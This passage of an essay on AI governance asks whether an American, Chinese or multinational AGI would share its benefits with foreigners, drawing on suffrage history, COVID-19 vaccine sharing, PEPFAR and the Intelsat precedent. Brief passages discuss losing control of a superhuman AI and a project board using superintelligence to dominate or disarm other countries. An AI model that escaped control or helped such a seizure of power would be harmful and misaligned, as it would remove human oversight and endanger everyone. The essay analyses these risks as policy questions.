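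Jackson Wagner replied that Xi's record is mixed. Xi has campaigned against inequality and corruption, and China has greatly reduced extreme poverty. But he also opposes "welfarism", his term for generous benefits that make people lazy. In recessions, his government has preferred investing in strategic industries to giving households money. The basic pension for elderly people in the countryside averages only about 200 yuan ($30) a month. Almost 300 million rural migrants work in China's towns and cities, and many can't fully use the public schools and health care there because their household registration is elsewhere.

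Wagner also thought American policy was more likely to change. If AI took most people's jobs, voters could elect a government that paid everyone an income, and politicians might keep calling the system capitalism, much as China's leaders still call theirs socialism. The Democrats' gains in November, after a campaign in which AI was prominent, make this view slightly more plausible.

China's treatment of minorities is the most serious objection to the hope that it would share the wealth. Around a million Uyghurs and other Muslims passed through detention camps in Xinjiang, where the state built an exceptionally intrusive surveillance system. Wagner described the CCP as governing for the benefit of the majority. Such a government could share wealth widely among the Han Chinese, who are over 90% of the population, and still treat people outside the majority terribly. Foreigners would be in a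 position more like the Uyghurs' than like that of the Han majority.

The United States has treated minorities terribly too, but its minorities eventually gained votes and lawyers. This difference comes from institutions more than from culture. In *The Asian Values Thesis Revisited*, a 2011 study of survey data from 87 countries, Christian Welzel found that the apparent gap between Asia and the West in support for personal freedom, gender equality and liberal democracy disappeared after he controlled for education and access to knowledge. Japan scored higher than the United States. Taiwan, where most people have Chinese ancestors, is a democracy.

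Neither country would necessarily share the gains from AI with foreigners. A Chinese dividend would probably go to Chinese citizens, just as Sanders's would go to people in the United States.

### Whether the choice of country matters much

Mitchell Porter suspected that the differences between political systems would look small on a scale that included superintelligence, just as the distance between a chimpanzee and Einstein would. Neither the *Federalist Papers* nor the *Communist Manifesto* provides for a being with the power of a god, so it is hard to infer from a country's constitution how its superintelligence would treat anyone. The personalities of a few people and the humaneness of the surrounding culture might matter more.

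This argument is persuasive if the AI acts on its own values. If it obeys orders, the political system still helps decide who gives them. Small differences in the AI's initial instructions could also have very large effects. Telling it to respect "citizens" would lead to quite different results from telling it to respect "people" once it could carry out the instruction everywhere.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark objects to racing to secure a democratic lead, and his objection applies whatever one thinks of America or China. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control a system much smarter than humans, so the country that built one first would probably lose control of it. Everyone would then suffer, and foreigners would have no reason to care which country had won.

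A clear preference for American AI does not justify every effort to help America win. A commenter called R S suggested comparing a 15% chance of catastrophe if the United States leads with 22% if China does. If the United States has a 70% chance of leading, the overall risk is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 22%, or about 17%. If a faster race raised America's chance of leading to 90% but made each country's AI three percentage points riskier, the overall risk would rise to almost 19%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a foreigner could prefer an American AI and still oppose the race. Grunewald also pointed out that the realistic choice is more often between China getting AGI three months after the United States and getting it a year after than between one country's AGI and the other's.

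### Rights stated for everyone

Even if the United States won and kept control of its AI, the generalisation claim would hold only if something extended fair treatment from American voters to everyone else. Universal rights, a wider electorate or voters' concern for others could each do this, under different conditions.

The Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, and does not mention nationality. ChristianKl, replying to Tomás B., conceded that American governments often act from self-interest and later describe it as altruism, but thought that having an ideal of equal human rights still mattered, because an AI might adopt the ideal rather than the practice. JenniferRM made a similar argument from American history, noting that slaves helped build the White House and Barack Obama later lived there.

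That change was slow. Black Americans in the South could not reliably vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, 189 years after the Declaration. The ideal gave reformers a powerful argument, but ending slavery took a civil war, in which about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union. An AI that had permanently enforced American law as of 1850 would have preserved slavery despite the Declaration's ideal.

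American courts have mostly declined to extend constitutional rights to foreigners abroad. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a warrantless search by American agents. In 2020 it said that, as a general principle, foreign citizens outside American territory have no constitutional rights. The main exception came in 2008, when the Court let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention, largely because the United States had complete control of the base. By that reasoning, an American AI that gave Washington real control over other countries might strengthen their residents' legal claims, though a ruling in their favour would help only if the person directing the AI obeyed it.

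Writing universal rights into the AI would reduce dependence on courts. Developers could easily do this now, since a rule against mass surveillance of any population is no harder to write than one that protects only Americans. The Anthropic dispute suggests that governments would resist even the narrower rule.

### Why elites shared the vote

Foreigners might also hope to gain the vote, as workers and women did after being outsiders in their own countries. How much hope this history should give them depends on why the people who already had power agreed to share it.

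In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. The elites gave away power rather than money because the poor were only occasionally organised enough to revolt, and had no reason to believe that payments would continue once the danger had passed.

Imagine a country that produces 100 units of wealth a year, of which the rich leave 20 for the poor. This year the poor are organised and could overthrow the government. A revolt would do a lot of damage but leave them with 45 a year. Over ten years, they would get 450 by revolting and 200 by doing nothing.

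If the rich gave up their entire income this year and then went back to leaving the poor 20 a year, the poor would receive 100 + (9 × 20) = 280, so they would still do better to revolt. A promise of 50 every year would be worth more, but the rich could break it as soon as the threat of revolt passed. If the rich gave the poor the vote instead, the poor could take 50 a year through taxes, for a total of 500. The poor would no longer want to revolt, and the rich would keep 500 instead of losing everything.

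The vote works here because it is hard to take back. If the poor could revolt every year, the rich could pay them 45 a year and keep political power. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this helped explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

There is good evidence that fear of revolution mattered in Britain. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that constituencies near the farm riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. Fear of revolution explains votes for women less well. New Zealand's women gained the vote in 1893, when nobody expected them to revolt.

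Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed a rival explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). In their account, most of the elite gain from a larger electorate even if nobody threatens them, because politicians who need more votes switch from favours to public goods, as in selectorate theory.

If a town has £10,000 to spend and 1,000 voters, a candidate can win by promising about £20 each to 501 of them. A sewer would be worth £12 to every resident, but a candidate offering it would lose to the one offering cash. No voter knows who will be in the next majority, so each can expect £10 on average. If the town let 4,000 people vote, the same money would give each member of a bare majority only about £5, and the candidate offering the sewer would win. The original voters would then get £12 instead of an average of £10, so they have a selfish reason to share the vote.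 Lizzeri and Persico connect this with Victorian Britain, where growing cities badly needed clean water and drains, and spending on them rose as patronage declined.

### What a dominant system would change

In the numerical example about revolt, the poor were certain to win. If a failed revolt would leave them with nothing, they need more than a 44% chance of success (200 ÷ 450) for a revolt to be worth trying. A dominant system would bring that chance close to zero. The rich would then have nothing to fear, so they would have no reason to offer the vote. If machines also did all the work, the rich would not even need to leave the poor 20 a year.

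The motive that Lizzeri and Persico describe could remain, because it comes from competition among people who already have power. If American parties still competed for control of a dominant AI, some voters might want a larger electorate to stop politicians from using the AI to enrich a few favourites. But if one person controlled the AI permanently, politicians would have no elections to compete in, and this motive would disappear too.

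Neither motive has done much for people abroad. Britain eventually responded to unrest in India by granting independence, and it never offered Indians seats at Westminster. India had nearly eight times Britain's population, so Indian voters would have governed Britain. France made its colonial subjects citizens in 1946 but gave them few seats in the National Assembly, after the politician Édouard Herriot warned that France might become a colony of its former colonies. If foreigners could vote on how an American AI was used, they would outnumber Americans by about 23 to 1. Independence was a good outcome for India, but a country cannot become independent of a dominant AI unless whoever controls the AI agrees.

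Some countries have given foreigners the vote without being threatened. New Zealand has let permanent residents vote in national elections since 1975, whatever their citizenship. But those people live in New Zealand and pay its taxes, and no country has given a national vote to foreigners simply because its decisions affect them.

### Voters' concern for people abroad

Countries have sometimes spent heavily to help foreigners out of concern for them, even when those foreigners had no vote and no means of threatening them. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades using its navy to suppress other countries' slave trades. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that the effort cost Britain almost 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

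Most British adults could not vote either. They pressed Parliament through petitions, pamphlets and sugar boycotts, so free speech and a free press probably mattered more than the size of the electorate. This supports Grunewald's point about openness, because people can object only to cruelty they know about. The campaign still took about fifty years to end slavery in most of the empire, and Parliament compensated the slave owners instead of the slaves.

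Concern for others can also leave out foreigners and animals. Americans donate generously, but only around a twentieth of their giving goes to international causes. One commenter told Tomás B. that China had practically no concept of animal welfare, and another replied that Buddhists had long regarded animals as sentient. American voters don't set a good example on animal welfare, since the federal law on humane slaughter does not cover chickens, which make up most of the roughly ten billion land animals killed for food in the country each year.

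A very productive AI would make it much cheaper for Americans to help foreigners. If it raised American output from around $30 trillion a year to $300 trillion, 1% of the total would come to about $380 a year for every person outside the United States, which would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by about a third. Voters who cared only slightly about foreigners might agree to this. But they might not, since rich countries were slow to share COVID-19 vaccines even though sharing them was cheap.

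A Chinese leader could be equally generous, and would not have to persuade an electorate. But foreigners would then depend on the character of one person or a small committee. A commenter, momom2, expected more extreme outcomes from a Chinese lead, with a higher chance both of a benevolent world ruler and of suffering on a vast scale. Millions of voters are less likely than a single ruler to be extremely kind or extremely cruel. A foreigner who fears the worst outcome more than they hope for the best therefore has a reason to prefer the American AI, but only while American voters can still decide what it does. If a president no longer had to listen to them, the foreigner would depend on the ruler's character in either case.

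## How democracies shared COVID-19 vaccines and medical aid

In 2021 the whole world wanted COVID-19 vaccines, and there were not enough of them. Most of the governments that had bought the early supply were elected, so their choices are good evidence of how democracies treat foreigners when they hold something scarce and life-saving. No court could order these governments to share, and foreigners had no vote, so the only reasons to share were voters' concern for people abroad and whatever benefit the governments saw in helping.

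### Who got the first doses

Rich countries ordered vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. *More Pain, More Gain!*, an article on the drug industry and vaccine access, counts at least 45 of these advance agreements. The United States and Britain signed nine each and Canada eight. Ordering several vaccines was sensible because most might have failed, and the orders helped pay for trials and factories that later served everyone. But several worked, which left the buyers with claims to far more doses than they needed. High-income countries, with about 14% of the world's people, had reserved more than half of the doses, according to *A new definition for global bioethics*.

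COVAX was supposed to prevent this. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations set it up in 2020 to buy vaccines for all its members. Donors were to pay for enough doses to cover up to 20% of the population in 92 poorer countries. It aimed to have two billion doses by the end of 2021. But joining was voluntary, and rich members could still make their own deals. Some of COVAX's deals were also loose. According to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*, it had a "memorandum of understanding" for 500 million doses from Johnson & Johnson and only a "statement of intent" for 200 million from Sanofi and GSK.

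Governments also kept doses at home. The United States had contracts that gave it first claim on vaccines made there, though it never formally banned exports. It stockpiled millions of AstraZeneca doses that its own regulator had not authorised, and in March 2021 it lent about four million of them to Mexico and Canada. The European Union required companies to get permission to export, and Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. The EU still exported far more than the United States did, mostly to countries that could pay. India, a much poorer democracy, did the most damage to COVAX when it suspended exports that spring during a terrible wave of infections, because COVAX had been counting on an Indian manufacturer for much of its early supply.

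COVAX planned to deliver 100 million doses by the end of March but delivered 38 million, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. By the end of the year it had delivered 957 million, less than half of its original target, and contracts reserved a fifth of those doses for high-income countries, as *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports. By December, low-income countries, which have about 8% of the world's people, had received 73 million doses, less than 1% of the 9.7 billion given worldwide.

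By then rich countries were giving third doses. About 4.3% of the world's population had received a booster by 8 December 2021, or roughly 340 million doses. That many doses would have fully vaccinated about a quarter of people in low-income countries, where fewer than 4% had been.

### What the shortage cost

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented in 185 countries, excluding China, in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. In their model, people catch the virus, recover or die, and can catch it again as their immunity fades. For each country, they adjusted the model until it reproduced the actual deaths, which let them infer how fast the virus was spreading at each point. They then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines and counted the extra deaths.

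The researchers estimated from officially reported COVID-19 deaths that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in a year. Many countries record deaths poorly, so they also made an estimate from excess mortality, the number of deaths above normal, which came to 19.8 million. They estimated that about 599,300 more deaths would have been prevented if every country had met the WHO's target of fully vaccinating 40% of people by the end of 2021. Meeting COVAX's lower target of 20% would have prevented 156,900 more.

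| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people | Further deaths prevented at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 66 | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 37 | 51,110 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 22 | 347,500 |
| Low | 3.6% | 2.7 | 200,000 |

The published range for the main estimate, 19.1 to 20.4 million, makes it look more certain than it is. The model assumes that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, though many would surely have stayed home more. Excess mortality also has to be partly estimated in countries that don't register most deaths. For low-income countries, the estimate of deaths prevented is about nine times higher when based on excess mortality than when based on reported deaths.

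Watson and colleagues calculated the 599,300 figure by adding doses without taking them away from anyone, so it shows what a larger supply would have achieved. Sharing the existing supply more fairly would have led to some deaths in rich countries. There would have been few if the doses had come from boosters for healthy young adults, but many if they had come from unvaccinated old people.

I was surprised that the figure is only 3% of the deaths that vaccines prevented. Poor countries have young populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed the old, so doses were distributed more unequally than deaths from the disease. But rich countries vaccinated healthy 30-year-olds at home before nurses in Africa, rather than rationing doses by age worldwide. They would probably have done the same if the disease had killed the young.

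### Vaccines from China and Russia

People outside the United States who could not get an American vaccine in early 2021 might well have got a Chinese one. According to Health Policy Watch's *China, not COVAX, Led Vaccine Exports to the World’s Middle Income Countries*, China exported about 1.26 billion doses in 2021, more than COVAX delivered. Chinese companies also made 17 agreements to manufacture vaccines in 15 other countries.

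China sold about 95% of these doses. Most went to upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil, and only 2.55% went to low-income countries. Nine of the ten places that received the most free doses belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment. The vaccines were also less effective. The WHO put Sinovac's efficacy against symptomatic illness at 51% and Sinopharm's at 79%, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Russia and China’s Vaccine Diplomacy*. Exporting was easier for China than for most countries because it had very few infections, so sending doses abroad caused hardly any Chinese deaths.

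Russia offered less and preferred selling vaccines to donating them. The Hindu reports that Russia's contribution to COVAX was tiny, partly because it could not produce many doses.

The democracies were slower than China to share vaccines but donated more. In May 2021, when about half of Americans had received a first dose, President Joe Biden promised 80 million doses to other countries. By then China had exported 668 million, according to the South China Morning Post, but donated only 2.4% of them, about 16 million. The United States later donated well over half a billion. It also gave COVAX about $10 per American, while China gave about seven cents per person, by the Lowy Institute's count. That funding mattered most in Africa, where COVAX supplied 66% of the doses that countries had received by June 2022, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a review of the initial vaccination effort.

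Brazilians had reason to be grateful to China, and Malawians had more reason to be grateful to COVAX's donors, though both waited a long time. Both also benefited from rivalry between donor countries. Biden said publicly that he wanted to counter Chinese and Russian influence. A country with a dominant AI system would have no rival to compete with for influence, so it would lose that reason to be generous.

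### An American programme for foreigners with HIV

The best evidence that elected governments can treat outsiders well is the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). President George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, when HIV was killing millions of Africans who could not afford the medicines that kept Americans alive. Congress approved it within months, with a House vote of 375 to 41.

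KFF's *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) puts the programme's total funding at more than $130 billion, including American contributions to the Global Fund, which also fights tuberculosis and malaria. PEPFAR supported treatment for 20.6 million people in 2024. It estimates that it has saved 26 million lives, though this depends on a guess about what would have happened without the programme. If the estimate is roughly right, each life saved cost about $5,000. The budget for 2026 is $6 billion, or about $17.50 per American.

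Few voters gained anything from PEPFAR. The campaign for it was mostly moral, though some officials also argued that AIDS could destabilise whole countries. It united AIDS activists and Black members of Congress with evangelical Christians, who rarely agreed with the activists on other issues. Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative who had spent decades opposing foreign aid, said in 2002 that he was ashamed of having done so little about AIDS.

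Price mattered too. Bush told Congress in his speech that the price of a year's AIDS drugs had fallen from $12,000 to under $300. It had fallen largely because Indian companies had started making cheap copies. At the old price, drugs for 20 million people would have cost $240 billion a year, and shame would not have persuaded Congress to pay that much.

Most Americans did not demand PEPFAR, and many have probably never heard of it. In surveys they typically guess that foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it has been about 1%. They did not punish politicians for the programme, and committed minorities in both parties rewarded them for it. In a democracy, a small group can do a great deal for outsiders if everyone else is willing to let it.

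Those supporters also decided what kind of help foreigners got. From 2006 until Congress dropped the rule in 2008, the law required a third of prevention money to go to programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. Ugandans had no say in that rule, or in the 2023 dispute about abortion that stopped Congress from renewing PEPFAR for the usual five years.

### What Congress and the courts did in 2025

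On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump froze foreign aid. A waiver soon allowed PEPFAR to resume HIV treatment, testing and care for pregnant women, but it excluded most prevention. The administration then cancelled thousands of grants and closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run much of PEPFAR.

American law permanently authorises PEPFAR, so it can continue for as long as Congress funds it, and Congress had funded it. In June 2025 Trump asked Congress to take back $400 million of PEPFAR's money, and in July the Senate refused. But by September the White House budget office was withholding several billion dollars, according to *The Trump presidency*, an article on the administration's effects on global health. Some programmes had to cut their services by 30–50%. Congress then provided $6 billion for 2026.

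Aid organisations sued, and a federal judge ordered the government to pay them for work they had already done. In March 2025 the Supreme Court let that order stand by five votes to four. The judge also ruled that the government had to spend the money Congress had provided, but in August an appeals court decided by two to one that the organisations had no right to sue over that. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion of other aid just before its legal authority to spend the money expired.

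The courts therefore did more to get the organisations' overdue bills paid than to secure future medicine for the patients. The patients themselves could hardly have sued, because the Supreme Court said in 2020, in a case about PEPFAR's own rules, that foreigners abroad have no constitutional rights. Like the Marshall Islanders after the nuclear tests, they also had no senator who needed their votes.

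Fortune (2025) reported that France, Germany and Britain had also announced cuts to foreign aid. In a KFF poll, fewer than half of Americans wanted their country to play at least a major role in improving health in developing countries, although more thought the administration's changes had done harm than good.

### Projected deaths and observed ones

The most widely quoted forecast, from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, is that the cuts will cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range from roughly 8 million to more than 19 million. The study compared death rates in countries that received a lot of USAID money with those in countries that received little. According to UCLA, some of whose researchers worked on the study, USAID's programmes were associated with a 15% reduction in deaths from all causes. The projection assumes that the cuts are permanent,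 and it could credit USAID with improvements that had other causes, such as better government in the countries that donors prefer.

Other estimates are lower. The Center for Global Development expected 1.6 million deaths a year, and Brooke Nichols of Boston University calculated that cuts to USAID's health programmes had already killed more than 787,000 people, according to Devex.

These figures are calculated, and nobody has counted the deaths. The HIV figures can be partly checked. In Nichols's model, ImpactCounter, the PEPFAR cuts had caused about 175,000 deaths by January 2026 (broken down in DevelopmentAid's *One year on*). But worldwide AIDS deaths seem to have fallen, from an estimated 630,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). If the cuts caused 175,000 of the 2025 deaths, then without the cuts deaths would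 have dropped by more than a third in one year, which is hard to believe.

The gap is probably mainly because treatment held up better than the modellers feared. PEPFAR was treating 20.3 million people in the last quarter of the 2025 financial year, almost the same number as a year before (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, 2026). International HIV funding fell by 18% in 2025 (UNAIDS, *Ending AIDS starts with access*, 2026), but total HIV spending in poorer countries fell by only about 6%, because their own governments pay for much of it.

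Prevention suffered much more. The number of people starting PrEP, a medicine that protects against infection, fell by 41%, while the number starting treatment fell by 16%. In a survey by the AIDS charity amfAR, organisations reported closing more than 1,700 clinics and other sites. Only 166 organisations replied, less than a quarter of those contacted. Ungar (2026) notes in *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* that the worst-hit organisations may have been the least likely to reply.

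Most people who catch HIV because of the US aid cuts won't fall ill for years, so the death figures for 2025 can't show the cuts' full effect. UNAIDS's figures are also estimates that rely partly on clinic records, which clinics stop keeping when they close. Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International, told CNN that "we're flying blind". Trump's officials have said that no children died because of the cuts. That claim is much less plausible than even the highest estimates, since the administration stopped food and medicine for very sick children, and NPR's reporters have described individual cases (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026, *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts*).

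### When voters' governments share

PEPFAR and vaccine sharing differed mostly in how much they would take from voters at home. Americans could send HIV pills to Kenya without going short themselves, because the factories could make more and most Americans with HIV already had treatment. In early 2021, a vaccine dose sent to Kenya meant that an American or a German had to wait, and politicians who gave doses away would have lost votes at the next election. They shared generously once most people at home who wanted a vaccine could get one.

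Lenacapavir, a newer HIV medicine, fits this pattern. This twice-yearly injection prevents infection and has a list price of about $28,000 a year in the United States. From 2027, generic versions should cost $40 a year in eligible poorer countries. Its maker, Gilead, loses almost nothing by licensing these generics, because those countries could never have paid the American price. It did not extend the licence to Brazil, where it hopes to sell the drug for more. Even the Trump administration has promised to help provide the injection to three million people.

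Low cost made PEPFAR possible but did not protect it in 2025, when the programme cost each American less than a takeaway dinner. Law helped somewhat. Presidents of both parties continued the programme after a Republican started it, and Congress kept funding it after another Republican president turned against it. Without an annual budget line and permanent legal status, it would probably have disappeared along with USAID. But the law left the executive in charge of the payments, and one president could stop them faster than Congress or the courts could restart them. COVAX had even less protection, because most of what rich countries promised it was only pledged, while they signed contracts for their own vaccines.

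The recipients who suffered least had some capacity of their own. South Africa pays for most of its HIV treatment, so it could continue some of it without PEPFAR. *The cost of the plunge* still estimated that adult AIDS deaths there would rise by 33–38% over four years if the government did not replace the American money.

### Why computing power matters

AI resembles the HIV medicines in one respect. A leading model is very expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, and a clinic in Malawi can use a copy without taking it from anyone in Ohio. If copying were all that mattered, voters' mild goodwill might be enough for democracies to share it.

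Running the model, unlike copying it, requires chips and electricity, and an hour of chip time given to a clinic in Malawi can't also be sold to an American bank. Suppose the hour is worth $2 to the clinic and the bank would pay $10 for it. Giving it to the clinic then costs the provider $10, however cheap the software was to copy. Donating chip time costs more as companies find more profitable uses for AI.

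Voters may also never feel that they have enough AI. Two or three vaccine doses protected most people, so rich countries eventually met demand at home and started to donate vaccines. Nobody knows how much computing power an American would want from a very capable AI. If Americans always want more, foreigners could wait indefinitely for America to start sharing it. On the other hand, an AI that made America many times richer would let it build many more data centres, and a small share of those could do a lot for the world's poorest people. That share would still need to be required by law, preferably one that allocated it automatically.

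Voters had a selfish reason to vaccinate foreigners, because the virus could mutate abroad and come back. Self-interest could discourage them from sharing AI, because a very capable model, unlike a vaccine, might be used against the country that supplied it, for example to design a weapon or break into a bank. That risk would give a government a respectable reason to withhold the best models, and foreigners would struggle to tell when it was an excuse.

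It could instead keep the model at home and let foreigners use it over the internet. That would be safer, but it would also let a president quickly cut off a whole country. Trump ordered a freeze on aid to South Africa, including its HIV funding, based on false claims about discrimination against white farmers. Countries that wanted to avoid this would need their own data centres and a model they could run without permission. India's ability to make its own HIV drugs similarly gave poor countries a supply that did not depend on American voters. But no president could then switch off a country's copy of the model if someone misused it.

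## A joint AI project run by several democracies

Several governments could own one powerful AI together, so that no president alone could cut foreigners off from it and no country could misuse a private copy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes that a coalition of democracies build the first AGI this way. The note is unfinished, and Forethought holds its conclusions weakly. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the group explored a joint project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, not necessarily as the ideal.

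### Why the first project might govern everyone

Whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it obeys. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle any question the AI's written principles didn't answer and could also rewrite those principles. The board would then control every later system the AI helped build.

If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. The board could still give power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls these abilities speculative. They depend on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outside help.

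A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can take the company over. Other governments could still restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding the equipment that makes chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong opponents outside. The proposal therefore makes a world government somewhat more likely in order to make it less dangerous. If the members ever agreed to do something terrible, hardly anyone else could stop them.

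### How the members would share control

Forethought still prefers governments to companies as owners, because company boards were not designed to hold political power and have not been tested at it. It also expects a government to take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without partners.

Having several governments in charge is meant to guard against a bad leader. In a simple model from Forethought, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is therefore 20% with one leader in charge, but 0.16% (0.2⁴) if four leaders would have to conspire.

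The model treats leaders' ambitions as independent, but authoritarian politics can spread between countries. Suppose that one time in ten it does, giving each leader an 80% chance of wanting autocracy, and that the chance is about 13% the rest of the time. Each leader's average chance is still 20%, but all four would want autocracy about 4% of the time, roughly 25 times as often as if their ambitions were independent. A coalition would still be much safer than a single leader, who would want autocracy 20% of the time.

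The coalition's leading member has also become a less reliable democracy. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), published two months after the proposal, no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) explains that the country still counts as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections.

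Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the chip industry. The United States would get 52% of the shares and votes, and the other founders 15% between them. Cooperative countries would receive another 10% of the shares, and later members could buy the remaining 23%.

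Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The rule about founders is essential because if only the founders' shares carried votes, the United States would hold 52 out of 67, or 78%, and could reach two-thirds alone. Yet the draft treaty accompanying the design includes only the two-thirds vote.

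The members would fix their voting shares in advance because a country might one day be able to create digital citizens. If a country of ten million people doubled its population this way every month, it would outnumber the rest of humanity within ten months and could take control under a system of one vote per person. One vote per country would also be unfair, since around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States.

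Fixed shares would become less proportionate as populations changed, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary. Forethought also thinks that designing a good world government is very hard and that people would do it better later, with AI's help.

### How Intelsat's temporary terms worked

The precedent for temporary terms is Intelsat, a consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. The United States had by far the best technology and began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share could not fall below 50.5%, no matter how many countries joined.

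On fourteen important matters, the United States also needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. If the members could not agree on some of these matters within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

The United States promised to renegotiate in return for control at the start. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required a report on permanent terms by January 1969 and an international conference within three months of the report. The United States kept its promise, although the new terms came into force three years after the members' target of January 1970. The permanent terms capped American votes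 at 40%, took management of the network away from the American company Comsat and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems.

The United States could have benefited from stalling the talks, because the temporary terms stayed in force until the members replaced them. But it had expected its lead to shrink, and it cared most about early decisions such as which type of satellite to use. It still needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. By the time of the talks, France and West Germany were developing their own communications satellite.

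An AI project's leading member might instead grow stronger every month. Forethought recognises that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for control now. The draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If superintelligence followed AGI within months, five years would be far too long, because by then the leading member might no longer need anyone's consent. It would be safer to reverse Intelsat's default, so that the project's authority to train new systems expired on a fixed date unless the members agreed on new terms. The other members would still need a way to enforce the expiry.

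Intelsat also benefited countries that had no part in founding it. The United States kept developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote each. But it wanted to win them over from the Soviet Union, so it chose satellites that could reach them with cheaper ground stations. Later, when competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, a rule against charging different prices meant it had to cut them in poor countries too. Rich countries came to resent this, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to care about foreign opinion. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

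### Counting people in orders of magnitude

Forethought argues numerically that leaving most of the world out of the coalition would sacrifice relatively little. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by 10⁸, or eight orders of magnitude. Going from 100 million to 8 billion multiplies it by only 80, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. The nine founders have about 760 million people, so including everyone else would add only about one order of magnitude.

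Forethought wants decision-makers to hold many different moral views, so that at least some of them think carefully and all of them have to compromise. Each extra person adds less diversity than the one before. Among 100 million people chosen at random from the whole world, a view held by one person in a million would have about 100 supporters, so adding billions more people would bring in few new views.

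The founders' citizens are not a random sample of the world's population. No founder has a Muslim or Hindu majority, and none is in Africa or Latin America. People with unusual views would also affect the project only if they had enough influence to change how their government votes. About a million Hindus live in Britain, but they cannot determine Britain's position. Only nine founding governments would sit on the board at first, so the number of decision-makers would rise from one to nine, less than a tenfold increase.

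Orders of magnitude are a poor measure of fairness. By that measure, a dictator sharing power with nine friends would be as large an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to 8 billion.

Apartheid South Africa is a real example. Around 1990, roughly 5 million of its 37 million people were white and had full political rights. Five million is 6.7 orders of magnitude more than one ruler, and 37 million is 7.6 orders of magnitude more. By this measure, apartheid was almost nine-tenths of the way from dictatorship to full democracy.

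Counting each person equally gives nearly the opposite result. Going from one ruler to 100 million people gives a say to just over 1% of humanity, and going from there to 8 billion gives a say to everyone else. The logarithmic scale is still useful for judging the risk of a leader like Stalin, because even a small group with real power can stop one. That supports preferring a coalition to one country, but excluding more than 7 billion people would still matter a lot, since they would have to live with whatever the coalition decided.

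### What a survey found about strong leaders

Forethought also worries that a worldwide electorate might choose authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people were open to having a strong leader or the army run their country. In the eight countries Forethought thought most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%.

The source is evidently Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which draws on a 2023 survey of almost 31,000 adults. It counts anyone who approved of military rule or of a leader whom parliament and the courts could not restrain. But the figure it gives for all 24 countries is 31%, which is the median. The 64% probably comes from weighting countries by population. India, where 85% approved, would then make up about two-fifths of the total, so the higher figure would reflect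 Indian opinion more than a worldwide pattern.

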